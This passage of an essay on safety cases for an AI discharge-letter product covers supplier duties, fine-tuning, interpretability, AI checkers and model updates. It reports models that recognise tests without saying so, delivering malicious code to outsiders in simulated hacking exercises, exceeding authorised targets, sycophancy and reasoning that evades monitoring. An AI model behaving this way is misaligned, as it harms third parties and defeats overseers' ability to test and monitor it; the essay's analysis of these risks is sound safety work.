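Those controls affect safety. Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training early on the open models because they had saved versions from during training. OpenAI's service gave them no such access for GPT-4o, so they used a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the task. Schreiber and Goldstein want suppliers to give customers saved versions and tools for monitoring misalignment. Without this access and these tools, the firm is responsible for a process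 it can only partly control.

The measurements also suggest how to divide testing between the supplier and its customers. Models given the same fine-tuning shifted by very different amounts, so fragility under fine-tuning seems to depend at least partly on the model. Every customer who fine-tunes a model needs to know how fragile it is, and the supplier can test this once for all of them. The supplier should therefore publish how each version changes under several typical fine-tunes, including ordinary medical ones. Each firm should then show how its own fine-tune changed the model.

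A firm could treat the supplier's results as a warning that a model is fragile, but not as a guarantee that a particular fine-tune is safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to establish a reliable upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. The case for giving the supplier a continuing duty is also weaker when it publishes the weights and a firm trains its own copy, because the supplier no longer controls the process and the firm can save and test as many versions as it likes.

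According to a footnote in the guidelines, when a firm fine-tunes a model through a supplier's service, the European Commission decides case by case which of them modified it, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. If the supplier keeps the weights, the discharge-letter firm might not count as the modifier, even though it chose every letter in the training data. That would be a poor basis for a safety case, because the supplier doesn't know what a good cardiology letter looks like.

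Under this division, the discharge-letter firm becomes responsible for every claim about how the fine-tuned model drafts letters. It can use the supplier's test results only to decide what to test again. The supplier remains responsible for the accuracy of what it published about the original model, and for running the training as it described. This modest version of prediction 4 requires less of a firm that modifies a model than the FAA does, but more than the EU's threshold does.

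The firm should first ask whether it needs to fine-tune the model. The London team that had GPT-4 write discharge summaries gave it only instructions and patients' notes, which a firm can read and withdraw. If fine-tuning improves the style but doesn't reduce omissions, it may not be worth producing the extra evidence.

If the firm goes ahead, it should give the original and fine-tuned models the same unseen records and instructions, and have doctors compare the letters blind. It should also test situations that are rare in the training letters, such as a missing blood result, to see whether the model leaves a gap or invents a number. The firm can run these tests without access to the weights, but the original model must stay available for comparison, and with a hosted model only the supplier can ensure that.

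## Does the division of duties survive when nobody can explain how the component works?

Almost every test the discharge-letter firm can run is a black-box test, which shows what the model does but not why. Buyers of older software were often in the same position, but the vendor could read its own code. A company that trains a language model can look up every weight and still be unable to explain why the model left a blood thinner out of a letter.

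Two of the predictions are harder to accept if nobody understands the component. Under Prediction 2, a mass-market supplier does not have to make a safety case for any particular use. Under Prediction 3, a buyer who puts the component to a critical use must get more evidence or make its failures harmless.

### Secrecy and inscrutability

A supplier may fail to answer a customer's question because it won't share the answer or because it doesn't know it. The usual reason with ordinary software is secrecy, but with a language model it is often inscrutability, meaning that nobody, including the supplier, can explain how the model arrives at its answers. A firm can usually tell which problem it has by considering whether the supplier could answer under a court order.

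| The firm's question | Who could answer it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training data include discharge letters? | The supplier | Disclosure or an audit |
| How often did the model leave out facts in the supplier's own tests? | The supplier | Disclosure or an audit |
| How well does the model summarise Welsh cardiology notes? | Nobody yet | A test, which either company could pay for |
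| Why did the model leave the blood thinner out of this letter? | Nobody, with any confidence | Better science |
| In which future letters will it do so again? | Nobody | Better science, and meanwhile a way to catch the error |

Escrow and audits work well against secrecy. An auditor can confirm which data the supplier used, whether it reported all its test results and whether customers get the version it tested. But most of what a supplier could put in escrow is a file of billions of numbers, which the auditor would understand no better than the supplier does. The FDA has suggested a confidential file on foundation models, which has the same limit because a supplier can put into it only what it knows.

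A single document can omit some facts because the developer withholds them and others because the developer doesn't know them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, has a section on what it redacts. It also lists as a limitation that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A regulator could demand the redacted passages, but not a description of a capability that nobody has detected.

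### What engineers lose

Conventional certification of critical software depends on engineers being able to read the program. They trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement. This helps them find missing functions and unneeded ones, such as the alignment routine that kept running after lift-off on Ariane 501. In a language model, no identifiable set of weights implements a requirement such as mentioning every blood thinner.

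Engineers also measure coverage, which is the share of the program that their tests have run. If no test has reached the branch that handles a missing blood result, they know they need to add a test for it. A language model has no such branch. Nearly every input goes through much the same arithmetic, and although some models use only some of their parts for each input, none of those parts is labelled "missing blood result". A test on a single letter could run most of the model, and the engineer would still learn almost nothing about how it will handle the next letter.

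When conventional software fails, engineers can usually find the fault. The Ariane inquiry traced the loss of a rocket to one unprotected number conversion, which a programmer could have corrected without changing anything else. If a model omits a blood thinner, the firm can reword its instructions or the supplier can train the model further, but nobody can remove only that fault. After either change, they have to test whether the omissions have stopped and whether something else has got worse.

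The most serious loss is probably the ability to predict failures outside the tests. Anybody who read the Ariane code could have worked out, without trying them all, that every value above the maximum would cause an error. A firm whose model has handled 1,000 letters correctly cannot work out what the model will do when a patient's record contains two contradictory drug lists, and can only test it on some such records.

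These losses would not have mattered to the developers of DUST-EXPERT, who justified using Windows without reading any of its code. Being unable to explain how a component works makes little difference in low-risk uses, where buyers never inspected its workings anyway. In critical uses, it removes much of the extra evidence described in prediction 3. The firm can still buy more testing, but the number of failure-free tests it needs grows in proportion to the reliability it wants to show, and doctors have to mark the letters produced in those tests.

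Inscrutability also weakens the record of wide use that buyers of mass-market software are supposed to rely on under prediction 2. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome expected a widely used program to become more reliable because users report faults and the developer corrects them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that a language model has a huge number of rare defects, which further training suppresses only imperfectly. A billion users will soon expose a common failure, but they may never report one that occurs only when a patient has two drug lists, and the supplier may be unable to correct it even if they do.

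### How far interpretability has come

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. If it succeeded completely, engineers could regain much of their old evidence. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards this for years by trying to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

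Two leading teams have moved away from the kind of explanation a conventional certifier would want. Such an explanation may still be possible, but a firm that has to write a safety case now should not plan on having one.

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that black-box monitoring may be getting weaker. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of trouble. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Anthropic models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

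Researchers have made progress on the more modest aim of getting a rough reading of what a model is representing at a given moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into text. The second learns to turn that text back into the numbers. If the second copy can reconstruct the numbers accurately, the text must have carried much of the information in them.

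The text can still be wrong or misleading, because this training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful explanation. The team therefore checked its main findings by other methods. The tool was useful in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, revealing cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

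A plausible explanation of how a component works is not enough. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that several popular interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. A supplier that offers interpretability results as safety evidence should at least show that the same method finds nothing in an untrained model.

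Cammarata is less cautious, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most neurons (the basic units of a network) in models with up to trillions of weights. An early image model was notorious for neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that model's design. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret.

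Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and if true it would help engineers a great deal. But a description of each neuron wouldn't be enough for a safety case. The firm would also need to know how neurons combine to make the model leave out a drug, and be confident that no other combination has the same effect.

These tools also affect the division of duties, because they need access to the model's internal activity. A firm that runs its own copy of a model can use them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models. A firm that calls a hosted model over a network gets only text back, so any evidence from interpretability has to come from the supplier. Prediction 2 still holds, because the supplier need not argue that its model is safe for discharge letters. But if only the supplier can examine the model's internal activity,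 it should do so and tell its customers what it finds.

### Tests that a model can recognise

If nobody can read the program, the safety case has to rest mostly on testing, and the newest models have made some tests harder to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recorded whether models attacked anyone outside the exercise in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. The company's more recent models seldom did so, and Opus 5.5 never did.

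Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether this apparently large improvement means that the later models behave better or are just better at recognising a test. The later models were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. These counts may understate how often models suspect a test, because the audit of Opus 4.6 found unstated awareness of being tested.

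Nobody has shown that this happens when a model drafts discharge letters, and there is less reason to expect it. A hacking exercise with a simulated internet contains clues that it is artificial, but the discharge-letter firm can test its product in the background on real records, giving the model exactly the input it would get in service. The supplier can't easily do this for thousands of different uses, which is a good argument for leaving tests of a particular use to the downstream firm. The firm would lose this advantage if it tested on invented patients with unrealistically tidy notes.

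### Safety of the model and safety of the system

People who study AI safety disagree about how much effort should go into the model and how much into the system around it. McDermid and colleagues call work on the model "upstream" safety. This work examines what a model can do, for instance whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, mainly through tests and experts who try to make the model misbehave. "Downstream" safety work starts from the harm a particular product could do in a particular place, and traces back through the chain of failures that could cause it.

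Upstream developers and downstream engineers would each find the other's evidence odd. According to McDermid and colleagues, attempts to get round a model's safeguards can succeed at rates of tens of percent, while a downstream engineer might need a dangerous failure to occur less than once in a million hours. They add that even such a high success rate may be tolerable in some uses, which upstream tests can't establish.

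McDermid and colleagues also say that downstream safety requires sight of the design, which an inscrutable model doesn't offer. They suggest that upstream researchers identify the general ways in which models go wrong, so that downstream engineers can work out what each would mean in their own product. Chemical engineers already do something similar with prompt words such as "omission", "commission" and "other than". In a discharge letter, these might correspond to a missing blood thinner, an invented diagnosis and the wrong drug. Models are also known to do worse on material unlike their training data, so the firm should ask what would happen at a hospital that uses different abbreviations. McDermid and colleagues describe linking the upstream and downstream analyses as a research problem, and for now a firm would have to improvise the link.

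The BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", gives both kinds of work a place in one safety case. Habli and colleagues, who include McDermid and Jia, build it from four modules:

- The ethics argument asks whether the benefits and risks are fairly shared. A hospital might save time while patients with unusual records get worse letters.
- The system argument covers the whole product in its setting, including the doctor, the ward and any automatic checks.
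- The purpose-specific model argument concerns a model trained and tested for one job, such as the fine-tuned model that drafts the letters.
- The general-purpose model argument concerns the supplier's original model, and uses the supplier's tests and independent audits. The firm can link it to the purpose-specific argument.

This structure fits the division of duties fairly well. The supplier could write the general-purpose argument without knowing about discharge letters, and the firm could write the middle two arguments. But the structure doesn't make up for missing evidence, and Habli and colleagues note that only preliminary templates exist for the general-purpose argument.

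They also show that engineers can set precise requirements for a component they don't fully understand. One of their examples is a neural network on a satellite that looks for wildfires. Engineers can specify what the alert service must do without describing how the network works inside. The service has to detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up, place each within 200 metres of its true location and raise no more false alarms than the existing service.

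The rest of the system can also reduce what the firm has to prove about the model. Habli and colleagues describe a drone in which an AI component keeps the flight steady, while a monitor prevents any sudden large change of direction from reaching the propellers. Designing the monitor requires knowing only how large a change is safe. Habli and colleagues accept that a component that recognises images is harder to monitor, because nothing on board can check what the picture really shows. A discharge letter is hard to monitor for the same reason, since the product has no correct letter to compare it with.

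Bloomfield and Rushby go further: they consider making opaque models trustworthy intractable, and want engineers to treat every AI component as an untrusted black box that something else must check while it is running. This extends the older practice of wrapping bought-in software to all AI. Their short position paper contains no measurements. Its central claim is that a system that relies on a language model for most of its work cannot be dependable without external checking. They admit that the checker will often have to be another AI model.

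### What a checker is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that admission. The share of letters that leave the product with an undetected error is:

share of drafts with an error × share of those errors that the checker misses

Suppose the model makes an error in one letter in 100, and the checker misses one error in 100. If the misses are unrelated to what makes the model err, an error gets through in one letter in 10,000. But if the checker misses 20% of the errors that this model actually makes, an error gets through in one letter in 500, which is 20 times as often.

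These figures are illustrative, but a firm could easily mistake one case for the other. It might test the checker by planting errors in good letters, such as swapping one drug for another, and find that the checker catches 99% of them. The model's own errors may be much subtler. A checker trained on similar text may also misread an ambiguous abbreviation in the same way as the model and approve the mistake. The small safety case for the discharge-letter product has the same weakness, because it relies on a trial with planted errors to show that doctors catch mistakes.

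A few shared mistakes are enough to make the checker much less effective. In the table below, a blind spot is an error that the checker always misses because it makes the same mistake as the model. The checker misses 1% of all other errors.

| Checking | Errors that get through | Letters affected in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| One checker, no blind spots | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
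| One checker, 1% of errors are blind spots | About 1 in 5,000 | 10 |
| One checker, 19% of errors are blind spots | About 1 in 505 | 99 |
| Two checkers with the same 19% | About 1 in 526 | 95 |

Adding a second checker with the same blind spots as the first achieves almost nothing. Ariane 501's two identical units were the extreme case. McDermid and colleagues think that using one AI system to check another is prone to shared failures unless the checker is a different model with different training data. Two apparently different models trained on the same data, they think, will probably have similar limitations. A firm that fine-tunes one copy of a model to write letters and another to check them should expect the checker to miss many of the writing model's errors.

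Secrecy makes this worse, and disclosure would help here. The discharge-letter firm could buy its checker from a different supplier, but it can't easily find out how far the two models' training data overlap, or whether one supplier trained its model on the other's output. The suppliers know much more about this than the firm does. They could disclose it with little effort and without making claims about any particular use.

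The firm can measure the checker's real miss rate only if doctors first find the model's real errors. If one letter in 100 has an error, 5,000 letters will contain about 50. A checker that misses 20% of errors would miss about 10 of these, enough to show that it is unreliable. Showing that a checker is reliable takes many more letters. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors, the firm would need it to catch about 300 in a row. That takes 30,000 letters, or 7,500 hours of doctors' time at 15 minutes each, and the doctors will overlook some omissions themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor, and demonstrating this may be the most expensive part of using one.

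False alarms are another problem. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of good letters, in 10,000 letters it will raise 495 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. Doctors who find that five out of six warnings are false may stop reading them.

The calculation also gives a reason not to follow Bloomfield and Rushby completely. Halving either the model's error rate or the checker's miss rate halves the number of bad letters, so improving the model is worthwhile even if nobody can ever prove it trustworthy. The actual reduction may be smaller, because a better model's remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to spot.

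### Which tasks have a reliable check?

Ordinary software can check an AI model's work when somebody can specify what makes an answer correct and the software has reliable data to compare the answer with. A good hospital staff rota is hard to find, but a short program can confirm that every shift has enough nurses and that nobody works two shifts at once. A proof-checking program can verify each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however the model found it. Software can also check the drug doses, dates and patient numbers in a letter against the hospital's records, but this check is only as reliable as the records. Because these checks work so differently from a language model, they miss few of the same errors.

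Computer code is an intermediate case. Running it against a set of tests does check it, but only for what the tests cover. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest running a model several times with slightly different inputs, which can reveal bias. The discharge-letter firm could change only a patient's name or sex and see whether anything else in the letter changes. This method finds errors that appear in only some runs, but not an error that the model makes every time.

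No reliable automatic check exists for much of the work people use language models for, including research and correspondence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe correctness in such work as "I know it when I see it", the same phrase an official used to describe the FBI's attitude to the Virtual Case File. The narrative part of a discharge letter also lacks such a check, because no record lists which scan result the family doctor most needs to know about.

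A doctor who treated the patient is a valuable check on the narrative because they know things that neither the model nor the record contains. But a junior doctor signing letters for a colleague's patients has only the record the model was given, and less time to read it.

Prediction 3 therefore still holds, but most of the work shifts from getting evidence about the component to designing the system around it. The firm's best option may be to give the model less to do. Ordinary software could copy the drugs, doses and appointments straight from the record into the letter, leaving the model to write only the account of the hospital stay. The firm would still have to show, using errors the model has actually made, that doctors catch enough of the errors in that account. If it can't, it should not sell the product for patients whose later care depends on the account being right.

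## What happens to the evidence when the model is updated?

Suppose the discharge-letter firm passes all its tests and starts selling its product, and three months later the supplier releases a new version of the model. Prediction 5, as amended after Ariane 501, is that evidence applies to one version of the software in one setting. If so, the firm has to gather its evidence again. Thomas takes almost this view of ordinary software, and the FAA's acceptance letters for aircraft components don't cover changed versions. But aircraft software can stay the same for years. A firm whose supplier keeps retraining its model needs to know whether any of its old evidence still applies.

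### Why an upgrade resets the record

People trust widely used software partly because other users have already run into many of its faults. Bishop and colleagues turn this into a minimum for the mean time to failure (MTTF), which is how long a program runs on average before it fails:

MTTF ≥ *e*·*t* / (*N*·*d*)

Here *e* is the constant 2.718, *t* is the total time that users have run the program, *N* is the number of faults it had on release, and *d* is the number of failures each fault causes before the developer fixes it.

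In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) derive an upper limit on the average failure rate of software after *t* hours of use. Users soon encounter a fault that causes frequent failures, and the developer fixes it. A fault that almost never causes a failure can remain for years, but it adds little to the failure rate. If the developer fixes every fault after its first failure, the worst fault is between these extremes and causes a failure about once every *t* hours. It has a 37% chance of remaining undetected, and on average it adds 1/(*e*·*t*) to the failure rate, so *N* faults add at most *N*/(*e*·*t*). If the developer needs *d* failures to fix each fault, the limit rises to *dN*/(*e*·*t*).

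A program with 10 faults, 2 failures before each fix and 10,000 hours of use has a minimum mean time to failure (MTTF) of about 1,360 hours. This is a limit on an average, so an unlucky buyer can still get a lower MTTF.

Suppose the vendor releases an upgrade that adds 5 faults, and users have run it for 100 hours. The new faults alone cap the guaranteed figure at 2.718 × 100/(5 × 2), or about 27 hours. The program may run for much longer, but its record is no longer a reason to expect that. Adding up the limits for the old and new faults shows that users would have to run the upgraded program for another 10,000 hours to restore the original 1,360 hours. If the vendor added five faults every 10,000 hours, the guaranteed figure just before each upgrade would be 1,360, 1,360, 1,250 and 1,170 hours. Bishop and colleagues therefore warn that a continuously changing product may never become more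 reliable overall.

This can matter even for a popular product. A million copies running at once accumulate 10,000 hours in 36 seconds, but the formula also depends on *d*. A doctor who corrects a letter and signs it without telling anyone has not reported a failure. If it took 1,000 failures to get each fault fixed, the 1,360 hours in the first example would fall to less than 3.

The formula does not work for language models. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that faults are separate, that each has a steady failure rate, and that fixing one does not affect the others. These assumptions are only approximately true of ordinary programs, where a repair sometimes introduces a new fault. A language model has no separate faults to count, so *N* has no value. Nobody can remove one fault without changing the rest of the model, so even a bug fix is an upgrade with an unknown number of new faults. *Safety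 Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions probably cannot support reliability claims about machine-learning components, because nobody can explain how the models work.

### The cost of starting again

The firm could test every version from scratch. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 letter in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, it must check about 30,000 letters in a row without finding one, because a model with exactly that error rate would produce such a run only 5% of the time. If the supplier updates the model every quarter, the firm has to check about 330 letters a day. At 15 minutes a letter, that would take about 15 full-time doctors the whole quarter, so they would finish as the next version arrived. If they found one dangerous error, the firm would have to check about 47,000 letters instead of 30,000.

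The letters must also be independent of one another and representative of the hospital's patients. Twenty letters about the same operation on the same ward may all be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent letters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with this problem. Allowing for the correlation would probably make the firm's task longer.

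A more modest claim is feasible. To show fewer than 1 dangerous error in 1,000 letters, the firm needs to check about 3,000 letters a quarter, which one or two doctors could do. It can therefore follow prediction 5 strictly if that error rate is acceptable, but would struggle to if the rate had to be ten times lower.

### How much old evidence can the firm reuse?

Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between reusing all the old evidence and discarding it. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses prior beliefs about the failure rate as a complete probability distribution and updates it with test results. Few people could defend every detail of such a distribution. With the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every distribution that fits them, and adopts the worst result.

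*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to cases such as a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system with a supposedly better one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the worst-case average failure rate is 0.11, because the method assigns all the remaining doubt to the possibility that the system always fails. Ten successful tests reduce the rate to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.001.

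The same equations can give rough figures for the discharge-letter firm. Suppose its 30,000 letters made the firm 95% sure that the old version made a dangerous error in no more than 1 letter in 10,000. The table gives the worst-case average number of dangerous errors per 10,000 letters from the new version.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No new tests | After 1,000 letters without an error | After 10,000 letters without an error |
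|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,500 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5,500 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

At 90% confidence, 250 hours of checking would bring the firm close to its old figure, compared with 7,500 hours for testing from scratch. The two results are not equivalent, because the table gives averages, while testing 30,000 letters gives a limit with 95% confidence. Still, a firm that can justify the 90% would save a lot of time.

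The main difficulty is whether it can. Engineers who replace a protection system know what they have changed and why it should be an improvement. The discharge-letter firm has only the supplier's word for both, and newer models are often worse at something. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four families of open models for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 expected from chance alone. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. In the Qwen family, for example, one truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7%.

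Fan and colleagues tested small models, mostly with adapted versions of the standard tests, so their figures may not apply to the leading commercial models. Still, the figures make 50% a more sensible starting point than 90%. The firm could become more confident by giving both versions of the model the same patient records and having doctors compare the resulting letters.

More testing cannot reduce the worst-case figure below what the assessor was willing to claim for the old system. Littlewood and colleagues found one exception, which applies when the assessor has some confidence that the old system contained no faults. Such confidence can be reasonable for a simple protection system, but nobody could seriously claim it for a language model.

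They also found that it is optimistic to use the old system's reliability record as a starting point for the new one, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better and this might seem cautious. If the old system was very bad, a slightly better replacement could pass the tests and still be unsafe. In one of their examples, the conservative failure rate after 10,000 successful tests is about 0.00014, whereas starting from the old system's record would give about 0.00008.

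Old evidence can also replace only a small amount of new evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work.

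### What updates have changed in practice

Vendors also change packaged software after customers have bought it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon program, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Some customers had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind so that others would meet new faults first. That setting controlled only the program itself, so they received the faulty file too.

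An update can also cause faults that are harder to notice than a crash. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought something felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

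A model's behaviour can change even if nobody has touched the model. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that one fault sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output of three models for several days, and a compiler bug affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. Customers could not have detected these faults by checking the model's name. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), called the faults intermittent and said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

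An update can also make a model safer. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did.

### How often do hosted models change?

In the best-known measurement of drift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. They compared two versions that OpenAI had openly distinguished by date, although the result is often cited as evidence of silent change. The newer version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and these would have broken software that ran the output directly, though a programmer would have ignored them.

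In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that suppliers had not announced. Every hour for over four months, they sent a short prompt, such as the letter "x", to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that something had changed. They found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one a year for each hosted model.

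Of those changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The weights are fixed once downloaded, but a company that hosts the model can compress it, run it with different software or replace it. Two hosting companies replied that they could not share details of suspected changes. The team found no changes in 19 models that OpenAI hosted itself.

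Many suppliers don't reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore searched for prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer in either of two ways. Even a tiny change to the model can alter which beginning is more likely. They monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. The company noted this in its public changelog, but a firm that never read it would have kept using the old name.

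Hourly monitoring by this method costs about 50 cents a year for each model, so the discharge-letter firm has no good excuse not to use it if it works on the supplier's model. An alarm does not show whether the change affects the letters, so the firm should then run its other tests. The method may also miss a change that does not affect the first word of the answer.

Smaller, less convincing studies suggest that a model's behaviour sometimes changes while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The supplier was free to point that name at a new version, so it broke no promise when the behaviour drifted.

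*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) makes the more serious claim that a dated version of GPT-4o changed between May and June 2026. Eight runs in May and eight in June gave opposite results. The researchers attribute the difference to a silent update because they could find no other plausible explanation. This is suggestive but does not establish what OpenAI did. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had monitored the same dated version from June to December 2025 and detected no change.

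*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found drift in the model it studied and notes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". The model went from writing out its reasoning on 59% of questions to doing so on all of them. One measured bias halved and another stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

Prediction 5 still holds given these findings, but a "version" has to include the software that runs the model, the settings and any hidden instructions, as well as the model's name and weights. A customer of a hosted model can see very little of this.

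### Pinned versions and notice periods

The simplest remedy is a pinned version, a fixed release that the firm keeps using until it chooses to switch or the supplier withdraws it. This would protect the firm from an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and give it time to test a replacement. Pinning does not prevent serving faults like Anthropic's, and the firm has to trust the supplier to keep the pinned version unchanged.

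The notice period matters as much as pinning the model version. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and OpenAI gave customers three months' warning before removing the preview of GPT-4.5 from its programming interface. A firm that needed to check 30,000 letters in 60 days would have to check 500 a day. It would have less than 60 days for this, because it would first have to fine-tune the replacement. The changes it made to the old model's weights do not normally carry over to a new one.

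### Working out what to test again

When conventional software changes, engineers use change impact analysis to find what the change affects and which evidence they must produce again. They trace the links from the altered code to the requirements and tests that depend on it. Nobody can trace such links inside a language model, but the firm can trace them in the safety case around the model. This is how a new version of the model would affect the small safety case for discharge letters.

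| Sub-claim | What happens to the old evidence |
|---|---|
| Drafts seldom omit or invent facts that matter to later care | Doctors have to compare new drafts with the records |
| The signing doctor catches most of the errors that remain | The facts about workload still hold, but the new model's errors may be harder to spot |
| Fine-tuning did not damage behaviour that the firm relies on | The firm has to fine-tune the new version and repeat the tests |
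| The model in service is the model that the firm tested | The checking procedure still works, but the firm needs new records |

The second row is easy to overlook. A doctor who has learned to look for the old model's typical mistakes may miss the new model's, even if it makes fewer. Updating the model doesn't affect the ordinary software that copies drug doses from the hospital's records into the letter, which is another reason to give the model less to do.

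### Regression tests and release gates

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a firm repeats after every change. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that firms using hosted models group these tests by risk and set a separate pass mark for each group. If a new version fails in any group, the firm reviews it before adopting it. The discharge-letter firm could have one group for records with blood thinners and another for records with contradictory drug lists. With a single pass mark for all letters, better grammar in thousands of routine ones could hide worse performance on the dangerous ones.

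Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models by hand with 25 programming prompts. Newer models failed some formatting tasks, while database and login functions stayed stable. One database function that had passed every test failed one the next day under the same model name. They suspect an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but identical prompts could also pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure may have been chance. They don't know how many repetitions are enough or how to choose the pass marks.

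The size of the suite also matters. If a new version makes a certain error in 1 letter in 100, a suite of 500 representative letters has a better than 99% chance of including at least one letter that triggers it. For an error in 1 letter in 10,000, the chance is 5%. A suite of this size is good for catching a bad update, but it cannot show that an update is safe enough for a demanding use.

The firm can limit the damage by introducing a new version gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which the operator starts small and expands as evidence of safe operation builds up. The firm could start with a single ward, where a second doctor checks every letter. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available for the other wards.

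### Plans for change and living safety cases

American device makers can get some changes approved in advance. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce them, and how they could affect benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

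If the discharge-letter product were a medical device, the firm might write a plan for moving to the supplier's next model. The plan could specify in advance the test records, the pass marks and the conditions for going back to the old version. Describing the change itself would be much harder, because the supplier decides what to change and may not have decided yet. The plan also wouldn't help with a change that the firm didn't know about. These plans suit a manufacturer that retrains its own model better than one that relies on a supplier's model.

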